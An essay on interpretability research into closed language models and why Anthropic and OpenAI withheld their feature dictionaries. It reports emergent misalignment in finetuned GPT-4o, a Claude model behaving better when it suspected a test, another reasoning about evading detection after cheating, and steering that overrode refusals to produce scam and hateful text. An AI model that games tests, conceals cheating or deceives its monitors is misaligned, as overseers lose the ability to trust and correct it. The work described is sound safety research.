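In 2025 and 2026, as in 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI made full releases only for open models. For their closed models, they shifted from large, browsable catalogues of features to mostly publishing small sets of features that seemed to explain a particular answer or behaviour.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin

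The Kobe Bryant experiment measured how much each feature influenced Claude's answer, but it covered only one layer and didn't show how one feature activates another. On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which includes graphs that trace such connections through all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its smallest commercial model.

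They rely on a different kind of dictionary, called a cross-layer transcoder. Where a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives, a transcoder reads what goes into a perceptron layer and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from layer $m$ can contribute to the perceptron output of that layer and of every later one:

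$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_\ell=\sum_{m=1}^{\ell}\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{m\to\ell}\,\mathbf{f}_m$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_\ell$ is the predicted output of the perceptron in layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{f}_m$ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer $m$, and $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{m\to\ell}$ is the decoder that maps them from layer $m$ to layer $\ell$. Anthropic's transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features in total. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method and applies it to an 18-layer model.

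To draw a graph for one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues replace the neurons with transcoder features. They keep the attention patterns that Claude used on that prompt, and add "error nodes" for whatever the features don't reproduce. With the attention patterns and errors held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. If a Texas feature receives 4 units from Dallas features, 1 from a feature for states and 1 from an error node (the numbers are invented), two-thirds of its input comes from the Dallas features. The researchers draw each contribution as an arrow, remove the unimportant ones, and group features with related meanings by hand.

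Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The main route through the graph runs as follows:

1. The prompt activates one group of features for Dallas and another for capitals.
2. The Dallas features activate features for Texas.
3. The capital features activate a group labelled "say a capital", which favours the names of capitals as the next word.
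4. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate a group labelled "say Austin".
5. The "say Austin" features raise the score of the word "Austin".

The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with something closer to a memorized association.

A graph describes the transcoder's imitation of Claude, which could reach the same answer through different steps. After labeling and grouping the features, the researchers therefore intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

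The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, noted which features represented California, and swapped these in for the Texas features on the original prompt. Claude answered "Sacramento". This is the most persuasive of the tests, because memorizing "Dallas, so Austin" would not explain why the swap produced California's capital. Some of the other agreement between the graph and the model is weaker evidence, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which makes the direct effects in earlier layers match the graph automatically. The researchers give most weight to changes in Claude's output.

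The published graphs are the successful cases. The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. In another example, Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for the word "rabbit" are active at the line break, before the model starts the second line, and suppressing them changes the rhyme. But the researchers found planned words like this in only about half of the poems they studied. Either Haiku does not always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

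Visitors could explore the graphs in the same interactive interface that Anthropic's team uses, and could open the example texts for a feature to judge whether "Texas" was a fair label. These texts came from public datasets, as in 2024. Visitors could not enter their own prompts, for example to test whether Haiku takes the same steps from Miami to Tallahassee, because Anthropic kept both the transcoder and Claude's weights private.

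### Tracing software for other models

Two months later, on 29 May 2025, Anthropic released a software library for making such graphs. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, and the library works on popular open-weight models. Neuronpedia hosts a version that lets people generate graphs on demand without programming.

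Tracing a model requires both the software and a transcoder trained on that model. Neuronpedia later listed public cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma. With these, anyone can run the Dallas prompt, suppress the Texas features and try other cities. The results show how well the method works and what a small open model does, but they can't confirm the Haiku graph, since two models may reach the same answer in different ways.

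### Persona features in GPT-4o

OpenAI's main study of this kind, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2025), used a dictionary to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had coined that term earlier in the year, after they finetuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

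They first showed that training on data other than code also produces the effect. They finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers in a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A second model graded replies to 44 such questions for malice and for illegal or unethical suggestions.

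The dictionary has 2.1 million features and takes its input from GPT-4o's middle layer. The team trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then used it on the model before and after finetuning. For each feature $i$, they computed the change in average strength on the test questions:

$$\Delta_i=\overline{f}_i^{\,\text{after}}-\overline{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature, at strengths that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent, and selected the ten that produced the most misaligned replies. Steering the finetuned models in the opposite direction with these features reduced their misalignment.

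The strongest of the ten is the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a role. Steering with it made GPT-4o write like a comic-book villain. Several of the others relate to sarcasm, including one that is active on long passages of satirical bad advice.

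Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its pretraining data, and that finetuning on wrong answers strengthens those that would give such answers. A model finetuned on bad car advice would then also take on the other personality traits of those characters.

The change in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This is limited evidence, because the team had ranked the features by how much they rose in nine of those misaligned models. Two other results are better evidence that the feature could serve as a warning. Its activity rose substantially when as little as 5% of the training answers were bad, while misalignment appeared in the tests only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Its activity also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but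 was more deceptive than before on other tests.

The researchers call this a fairly easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, they had questions that reliably brought it out, and the finetuning was brief enough that a dictionary trained on the original model remained usable.

OpenAI published much of what others would need to repeat the behavioural half of the study. The paper's appendix describes the training data and includes examples and the prompts used to generate it. Betley and colleagues had used OpenAI's finetuning service from outside the company, so other outsiders could train GPT-4o on bad advice and grade the replies themselves.

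OpenAI published labels and associated words for ten of the 2.1 million features, with example texts for the most important ones. The texts came from two public collections, one of web pages and one of chatbot conversations. Anthropic's 2024 pages had included no such conversations, and here they were informative, because they showed that the three main sarcasm features were most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. OpenAI does not appear to have released the dictionary, or code for running it on GPT-4o. Outsiders could therefore reproduce a misaligned GPT-4o but could not measure the toxic persona feature in it.

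The explanation has since held up on other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar search on four open-weight models. Misalignment finetuning again amplified features for jailbreak personas and sarcasm, along with deception and manipulation. Steering aligned models with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million documents from an open pretraining corpus for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits OpenAI's account of where the personas come from. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same search for GPT-4o because its pretraining data is private.

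### A finding about Claude Sonnet 4.5

Since 2025, some findings about the internals of new Claude models have appeared in system cards, the documents a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. One of the best-known findings is about Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. During tests for misaligned behaviour, the model's outputs often included remarks that the situation looked like a test. This made its good results hard to interpret, since its good behaviour might have depended on recognising the test.

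Anthropic's researchers looked for internal representations connected with Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested, and suppressed them while the model ran. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognizing the test. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda lists this work among the case studies that influenced his team's change of direction.

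Anthropic does not appear to have published feature pages for Sonnet 4.5, so readers had only a written account. Pages would have been useful because the interpretation depends on what the suppressed representations mean. A feature that is active on contrived tests might represent "this is a test", fiction, or suspicious requests in general. Suppressing a fiction feature could change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to recognising a test.

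### Turning activations into text

The next method dispenses with a fixed list of features. On 7 May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation vector in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build each one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, takes an activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the pair for making the recovered vector $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ close to the original $\mathbf{h}$, and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

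$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the mean vector $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The copies first learn from summaries of text that another Claude model wrote, which brings their score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in a different model, so a few paragraphs of English seem to preserve roughly as much of an activation vector as a few hundred active features did.

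The reward penalizes the verbalizer for a false statement only if it makes the reconstruction worse, and false statements do occur in its paragraphs. One explanation for the couplet about the rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the theme of the text, and that a claim is more likely to be right if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

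The researchers used the same couplet to test whether the explanations reflect anything that affects the model's output. At the line break, the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit, which matched the 2025 graph for Haiku. The researchers edited the text, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Opus with the difference between the two vectors. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering succeeded only about half the time.

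Anthropic also used the method before releasing Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, well before any Russian appeared in the reply. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed it to champagne. The researchers used the explanations to find faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They could confirm the method's guess independently by looking at the data.

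Claims about what the model suspects are harder to confirm. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the explanations showed signs that Claude recognized a test in 16% of cases in an evaluation of destructive coding actions, though the model never mentioned it. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. One would expect a higher rate in tests than in real conversations, and rewriting tests to be more realistic lowered it. Still, the percentages measure how often the verbalizer writes about tests, and nobody has a direct record of Claude's suspicions to compare them with.

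In a separate trial, automated investigators tried to identify the hidden motive that Anthropic had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the new tool and no access to the training data, they succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other methods.

Readers of the study can click through selected Claude transcripts and read the explanation for each highlighted token, much as they could read example texts on a feature page in 2024. To run the method themselves, they have to use another model. Anthropic released the training code and trained autoencoders for several open models. The thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* (instagraham, 2026) lists these models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration, and Lin and Chanin (2026) describe its part in the release.

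Anthropic could hardly release the verbalizer for Claude without revealing much of Claude itself. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the verbalizer has the same architecture as its target model and starts from that model's weights, so releasing the one for Opus 4.6 would mean releasing a finetuned Opus 4.6.

### The Jacobian lens and a return to neurons

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that needs much less computation, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which here records how small changes to the activations at one layer would change the activations near the model's output. Averaging it over many token positions gives one matrix per layer, which translates activations from the middle of the model into words the model is inclined to use,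 even if it doesn't write them.

For a model with a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, such a matrix has about 17 million entries, compared with about 537 million in the two matrices of the Qwen3-8B dictionary. A lens for Claude would be a small file, but outsiders would also need Claude's activations to use it. Anthropic released code for the method and, again with Neuronpedia, a demonstration on open-weight models. It also published invited commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from Nanda, who had reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model.

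In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version, called the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some token positions add mostly noise to the average, so the new version sorts activations into clusters, computes a matrix for each cluster and learns a weight for each. The weights mainly discard the bad clusters. They released the code, the lenses and a demonstration on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B.

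Other work supported by Anthropic uses no trained dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the ordinary neurons of open-weight models, which earlier researchers had considered too polysemantic to be very useful. They chose neurons by the texts that activate them and by what each neuron adds to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

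If this holds up more widely, researchers can use neurons to study any model whose weights are public, without needing the company to release a dictionary. This doesn't help outside researchers study Claude or GPT-4o, because they don't have access to a closed model's neurons or its dictionary.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from the programme that produced the dictionaries. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact, but over the previous year it had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic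 Vision for Interpretability*.

One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to reach. Another is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also points to real incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why the model acted as it did, and its visible output may not reveal this.

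The team now focuses on catching misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Anthropic already monitors its production models using tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

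## Why the dictionaries were withheld

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have publicly explained why it kept its dictionary weights private, though a staff member may have done so in an interview or podcast. Both companies gave general reasons for keeping their language models closed, but outsiders can only infer how far those reasons apply to a dictionary. Competition explains the decision better than misuse or cost, because even a small part of the decoder reveals a fact about the model that the companies treat as secret.

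### What the companies said

Templeton and colleagues describe Claude 3 Sonnet as proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons" and write that some of their decisions about the paper reflect this, such as leaving out the model's size. They present their examples as a partial list, so withholding the dictionary weights could be another such decision, but the passage doesn't mention them. It refers readers to a March 2023 company essay for Anthropic's thinking on safety and publication.

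That essay, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), divides the company's research into three areas. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks in general, and Anthropic usually doesn't publish it, to avoid speeding up AI progress. Alignment capabilities research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science examines whether models are really aligned, and Anthropic includes mechanistic interpretability in this area.

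The essay's only rule against publishing concerns capabilities research. Anthropic writes that it has focused on releasing "a steady stream of safety-oriented research". Read literally, the essay favours publishing interpretability studies, but it never mentions dictionaries or addresses whether a study's weights should be released with its findings.

In a footnote explaining why a safety-focused company needs its own large models, Anthropic argues that API access is not enough for interpretability research, which requires developing AI systems internally. The same argument implies that outsiders who can only query Claude cannot do this research on it, so more than a year before it published the feature pages, Anthropic understood that closed models hinder outside researchers.

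OpenAI gave no reason for keeping the GPT-4 dictionary private. In its announcement, the company wrote that it was sharing the paper, code and visualizations "to foster further exploration", and hoped the paper would make it easier for others to train large dictionaries.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) comes closest to giving a reason. In it, OpenAI cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models for leaving out GPT-4's size, hardware and training method. Anthropic gave the same two reasons for Claude, and in both cases they concern the language model rather than the dictionary. OpenAI also said it planned to share further technical details with selected third parties, who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

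After the release, a researcher on the Gao et al. paper answered questions on the forum LessWrong. The discussion covered training methods and the future of interpretability, but not the missing weights. The researcher doubted that GPT-4 was doing anything very dangerous internally, and expected most of the value of interpreting it to come from learning how such models do "all the impressive stuff", which competitors would presumably also like to know.

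### What a decoder column gives away

Anyone with one column of Anthropic's decoder could count its entries and learn the width of Claude's residual stream, which Anthropic has not published. Companies have treated such widths as secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues worked out the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), and OpenAI asked them not to publish the number.

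The width is a clue to the model's size. In a standard transformer with $L$ layers and width $D$, the layers contain roughly

$$12\,L\,D^2$$

weights. Meta's LLaMA 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so the formula gives 6.4 billion, close to the model's actual size. A competitor who knew only Claude's width would still have to guess the number of layers. The formula also fails for mixture-of-experts models, which have several alternative perceptrons in each layer. Even so, the width would rule out many possible sizes.

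For OpenAI, publishing GPT-4's width might have disclosed something more valuable, the amount of computing power used to pretrain the model. Gao and colleagues report the compute used to train their dictionaries only as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A dictionary's training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the number of features, the width and the number of training tokens. OpenAI had published the number of features and tokens for its largest dictionary, so the width was the main missing figure. With it, readers could have estimated that dictionary's training compute, and perhaps used the published fractions to estimate GPT-4's.

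Disguising the width would be difficult. If Anthropic had padded every decoder column with zeros and then rotated the result, the matrix would look wider, but its rank (the number of independent directions it contains) would still equal the true width. A complete and precise table of the angles between features would also reveal the width, because it would have the same rank. Anthropic's public maps are safer because they flatten those angles into two dimensions.

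Apart from revealing the model's width, the dictionary would be of little use to a competitor. Its directions are vectors in Claude's activation space, so using them requires Claude's activations. The paper already describes the training method, and the feature pages show many of the concepts. But keeping the width secret could be reason enough to withhold the dictionary, since a working decoder would reveal it.

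### Could the dictionary help people misuse Claude?

Steering can override a refusal that Anthropic trained into Claude. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for an email asking someone to send the user money, it refused. When they clamped a feature for scam emails to ten times its maximum, it wrote an urgent appeal for $1,000,000. This example is mild, because the request could have been innocent and most people could write a better scam without help. Other experiments produced worse results. With an unsafe-code feature at five times its maximum, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a bug that attackers can sometimes exploit. With a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, it alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for writing it.

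But steering requires access to Claude's activations, so someone who downloaded the dictionary couldn't use it to steer Claude through an ordinary chat window. The dictionary would add to the risk mainly in two situations.

The first is a leak of Claude's weights. A thief who also had the dictionary could start steering Claude immediately. Without it, the thief could still finetune Claude to stop refusing, or steer it with the difference between its average activations on requests it refuses and requests it accepts. Publishing the dictionary would therefore save the thief some work but would probably not enable much more harm.

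The second is a service that lets customers insert their own vectors into the model, because a public decoder would give them a catalogue of directions to try. Anthropic's steering service offered testers a list of features to choose from, so publishing the decoder would not have given them any new way to steer through it. The service's terms also already forbade bypassing Claude's ethical training.

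A more cautious version of the misuse argument is that Anthropic couldn't be certain in 2024 that Claude's weights would never leak, and it could not have recalled a dictionary once people had downloaded it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly wrote in a July 2026 statement on the company's website that open-weight language models may be riskier than closed ones because developers can't withdraw them and have great difficulty adding safeguards or monitoring their use. Only the point about withdrawal applies well to a dictionary, which cannot write an email or a computer program by itself.

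Amodei was responding partly to accusations that Anthropic wanted to ban open-weight models to protect its business, which he denied. The Next Web quoted a critic who thought Anthropic was reluctant because open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". That argument was about language models, but safety and competition also both favoured keeping the weights private in the 2024 decision, so the decision alone doesn't show how much each mattered.

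### How large the files would be

Nobody outside Anthropic knows Claude 3 Sonnet's width, but LLaMA 7B's width of 4,096 can serve as an illustration. The largest dictionary's encoder and decoder matrices would then each have 33,554,432 × 4,096 entries, or about 137 billion. At two bytes per entry, each matrix would take up 275 GB. The last column of the table leaves out dead features, which contribute nothing.

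| Dictionary | Entries per matrix | Both matrices | Both matrices, living features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 4.3 billion | 17 GB | 17 GB |
| 4M | 17.2 billion | 69 GB | 45 GB |
| 34M | 137.4 billion | 550 GB | 192 GB |

All these sizes would triple if Claude were three times as wide. The largest would be inconvenient to download, but researchers routinely download open-weight language models with 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at the same precision. Goodfire has also released dictionaries for a model of that size (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*).

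Anthropic could also have published the weights for only a few features. Each feature needs an encoder row, a decoder column and a bias, which total 8,193 numbers at this width, or about 16 kilobytes. In Anthropic's design, unlike OpenAI's TopK, the encoder can compute one feature without the others. The roughly 90 features in the paper's safety appendix would fit in 1.5 megabytes.

Documentation and support would take staff time, but OpenAI provided code and instructions for its GPT-2 small dictionaries. Cost might have discouraged Anthropic from releasing the 34M dictionary, but it cannot explain why the company released no weights at all.

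### The wider argument over publishing interpretability research

Some researchers worry more broadly that understanding models better will help people build more powerful ones. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, describe three ways this could happen. A study might directly produce a better network, give someone else the idea for one, or provide tools that let developers test improvements faster. They knew of no study that had directly produced a better network. As evidence that studies can give others ideas, they point to two papers on improving models that cited Anthropic's work on induction heads, the parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns, as a core motivation.

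According to a comment by Chan on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the post was partly a response to alarm on Twitter about H3, a language-model design that safety researchers feared was an advance resulting from interpretability. Chan knew of no real capability gains from interpretability work, especially none that had lasted in larger models. But Chan added that a single lasting success could have a very large effect, so the lack of known gains so far is limited reassurance.

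Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, takes a different view in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He credits sustained study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements to models. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Potts counts informal analysis and trial and error as interpretability. Training a dictionary is much more structured, so his examples provide little evidence about whether publishing one would speed up progress.

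A deeper disagreement is whether anyone can understand a model well enough to make it safe without also learning how to make it more capable. One contributor to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, identified only as Lucius, thought that alignment would require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, and that this would probably make models massively more capable. A commenter on the post called it "all one tech tree" and compared it to quantum mechanics, which led to both reactors and bombs.

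Another commenter thought publishing was clearly good because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a paper makes 100 interpretability researchers 10% more productive and 10,000 capabilities researchers 0.1% more productive. Each group gains the equivalent of ten extra people, but that is a much larger share of the interpretability field. This argument works only if interpretability papers help capabilities researchers very little, which the other side doubts.

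Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper suggested in the post that people should mostly avoid research that is too dangerous to publish. Nanda strongly opposed secrecy and wanted a large, thriving field. Lucius wanted researchers to prepare for secrecy by agreeing on ways to share sensitive findings privately, even if the agreements weren't legally binding.

Hobbhahn and Chan propose a compromise, which they call differential publishing. Researchers would publish low-risk work widely, but would first show a few trusted people any work with a high potential to advance capabilities. They consider fundamental insights the riskiest, because these can change how people design and train models. They think methods for detecting what a model represents carry less risk, and further examples of known findings carry very little.

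Anthropic and OpenAI published their training methods and scaling laws, which apply to other models, but withheld the dictionaries. A dictionary for one model is closer to a detection tool than to a fundamental insight. A company afraid of speeding up AI progress would do roughly the opposite, so that fear does not explain why they withheld the dictionaries.

Hobbhahn and Chan also worry about "leaking the alignment test set". If developers can see which signals researchers use to detect deception, they might train models that avoid those signals while remaining deceptive. This is a reason to keep some detectors private, but only a weak reason to withhold these dictionaries. Training Claude against its own features requires Claude's weights, and Anthropic already had both the weights and the dictionaries.

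The case for openness is stronger for tools than for ideas. In the replies, a commenter quotes the writer 1a3orn, who argues that technology improves through use and thousands of small changes, as cars and software libraries did. By this argument, the companies should have released the dictionary weights, because researchers can't improve a dictionary by looking at web pages of its features.

Publishing the details also helps researchers resolve contradictory findings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that inconsistent methods had made their results impossible to compare. If Anthropic published conflicting findings about a Claude feature, outsiders couldn't do such a study.

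Sharing the weights with a few trusted researchers would have fitted both OpenAI's 2023 plan and Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal. Neither company appears to have announced such an arrangement for its dictionary.

### What companies gain from showing features

A company can benefit from feature pages even if nobody can run the dictionary. The pages support its scientific claims and help it get credit for being early. They also give non-specialists something concrete to look at, which fits the "show, don't tell" motto in Anthropic's 2023 essay.

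They may also help with hiring. Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post noted that university courses often use the work of Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability team, although they disagreed about whether it made anyone a better engineer. A company whose research appears in those courses is likely to attract students who take them. One commenter guessed that the team was under pressure to produce insights that would help Anthropic build better models, while another thought it more likely that the team had almost full autonomy over its research directions.

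The pages are also evidence that a company works on safety, which can impress customers and governments as well as researchers. In *EIS XIII* (2024), his critique of the Claude study, Casper worried about how Anthropic "motivates and sells" interpretability in the name of safety. In the replies, commenters discussed the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the mistaken belief in governments that researchers had solved interpretability. One accused the firm of lying. Another said Anthropic's researchers had been clear about how much work remained, but thought that broad claims about "interpretable features for large models" had contributed to the misunderstanding.

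OpenAI released the study when people were questioning the company's commitment to safety research. Willison noted that two of the paper's nine authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left OpenAI within the previous month. They had led its Superalignment team, whose interpretability group carried out the study. The release let OpenAI show safety research, but that may not be why it published the study, since a project of this size must have begun long before they left.

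More recent findings can serve the same purpose without a public dictionary. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its natural language autoencoders had revealed Claude Mythos Preview thinking about how to avoid detection after it cheated on a training task. The finding reflected badly on the model but made the monitoring method look effective, and outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for it.

Releasing the weights would have brought more credit, because researchers cite the tools they use. But the pages and papers already provided most of the benefits without disclosing the models' widths.

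### Did retirement change anything?

Anthropic announced on 21 January 2025 that it would retire Claude 3 Sonnet, and did so on 21 July. The researchers' paper, posted to arXiv ten months later, still described the model as proprietary for safety and competitive reasons. This is weak evidence that Anthropic had reconsidered and reached the same conclusion, because the researchers may have left the old text unchanged. Anthropic does not appear to have released the dictionary since.

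GPT-4's retirement was more gradual. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-4o in ChatGPT at the end of April 2025, but developers could still use it through the API, and it is unclear when the last version became unavailable. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's code page still lists dictionaries only for GPT-2 small, and there is no sign that OpenAI released the GPT-4 dictionary elsewhere.

The competitive argument weakens once a model is retired. Carlini and colleagues published the widths of three older OpenAI models (1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002), reasoning that disclosure was "not harmful" because the models were deprecated. The same reasoning would seem to apply to Claude 3 Sonnet, unless a newer model has the same width. Anthropic also scheduled some of the most closely related models for retirement, with both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet due on 22 October 2025 and Claude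 3 Opus on 5 January 2026. Current models could still have inherited some of Claude 3 Sonnet's design, though only Anthropic knows whether they did.

The misuse argument has weakened even more. The public can no longer query Claude 3 Sonnet, so the dictionary could help only someone who had stolen the model's weights. There is now little reason to steal them, because anyone can download more capable models.

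Retiring a model also makes its dictionary less useful to researchers, who can no longer compare the dictionary's features with the behaviour of a model in public use. Anthropic could partly make up for this by publishing recorded activations with the dictionary's weights, so that people could run the dictionary on real data without access to Claude. The recordings would reveal the width of the model's activations, but so would the dictionary's decoder.

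## What outside researchers could and could not do

Most experiments on a feature require the model's activations as well as the dictionary, so publishing the dictionaries alone would have been of limited help to outside researchers. The table below compares five kinds of access. "Hosted steering" means a service like Anthropic's Beta Steering API. "Access to activations" means researchers can send in text and read the resulting vectors, but can't change them.

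| Task | Feature pages | Hosted steering | Dictionary without the model | Dictionary with access to activations | Open-weight model with its dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read example texts | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check specificity | Partly, on texts the company picked | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measure sensitivity on new text | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steer | No | Yes, for the features on offer | No | No | Yes |
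| Remove a feature | Only where the company shows the result | Yes, if the service accepts a strength of zero | No | No | Yes |
| Compare dictionaries | Roughly, by reading labels | No | Yes, by direction | Yes, by direction and activity | Yes |
| Monitor a deployed model | No | No | No | Only if the activations come from live conversations | Yes, for one's own copy |

### What a dictionary adds by itself

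Someone with the dictionary but not the model can compare dictionaries but can't do the other tasks. The encoder needs activation vectors from the model it was trained on, because each model has its own coordinates.

The dictionary would still give researchers the exact angle between any two features, which Anthropic's flat maps only approximate. That could settle the dispute in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* over the 15 safety-related features from the 1M dictionary that had no listed counterpart in the 34M one. With both decoders, a researcher could compare each of those 15 directions with all 33.5 million in the larger dictionary. If the width were 4,096, this would take about two trillion multiplications, which one computer could do in minutes. The researcher would then read the closest matches' public pages to check whether the meanings agreed.

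Activations without the dictionary would often be more useful. Researchers could label some texts themselves and fit a probe, a single direction that separates one kind of text from another. At the same width and two bytes per number, 10,000 activation vectors take up about 82 megabytes, compared with 550 gigabytes for the matrices of the 34M dictionary. With far more activations, researchers could train their own dictionary.

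Templeton and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a dictionary to probes. A dictionary only has to be trained once to yield millions of features, while each probe needs its own labelled examples. A dictionary can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. But they acknowledge that when researchers have plenty of examples, other methods may steer a model as well as features do, or better.

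Their work on the "code error" feature shows how much a researcher can learn by running new text through the model. The feature was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program, so it could have been detecting typos or something specific to Python. The researchers ruled out the Python explanation by trying the same mistake in C and Scheme, where the feature was also active. They ruled out the typo explanation with two more tests. The feature was inactive on an English sentence telling someone to "turn rihgt", and active on correctly spelled code that divided by zero. Outside researchers could read the feature's page but couldn't test the feature on their own text.

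### Why example texts can mislead

Reading examples is the test anyone could carry out on Claude or GPT-4, but it can mislead even when the examples look consistent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied the neurons of BERT, an early language model from Google, by running large collections of sentences through it and reading the ones that activated each neuron most.

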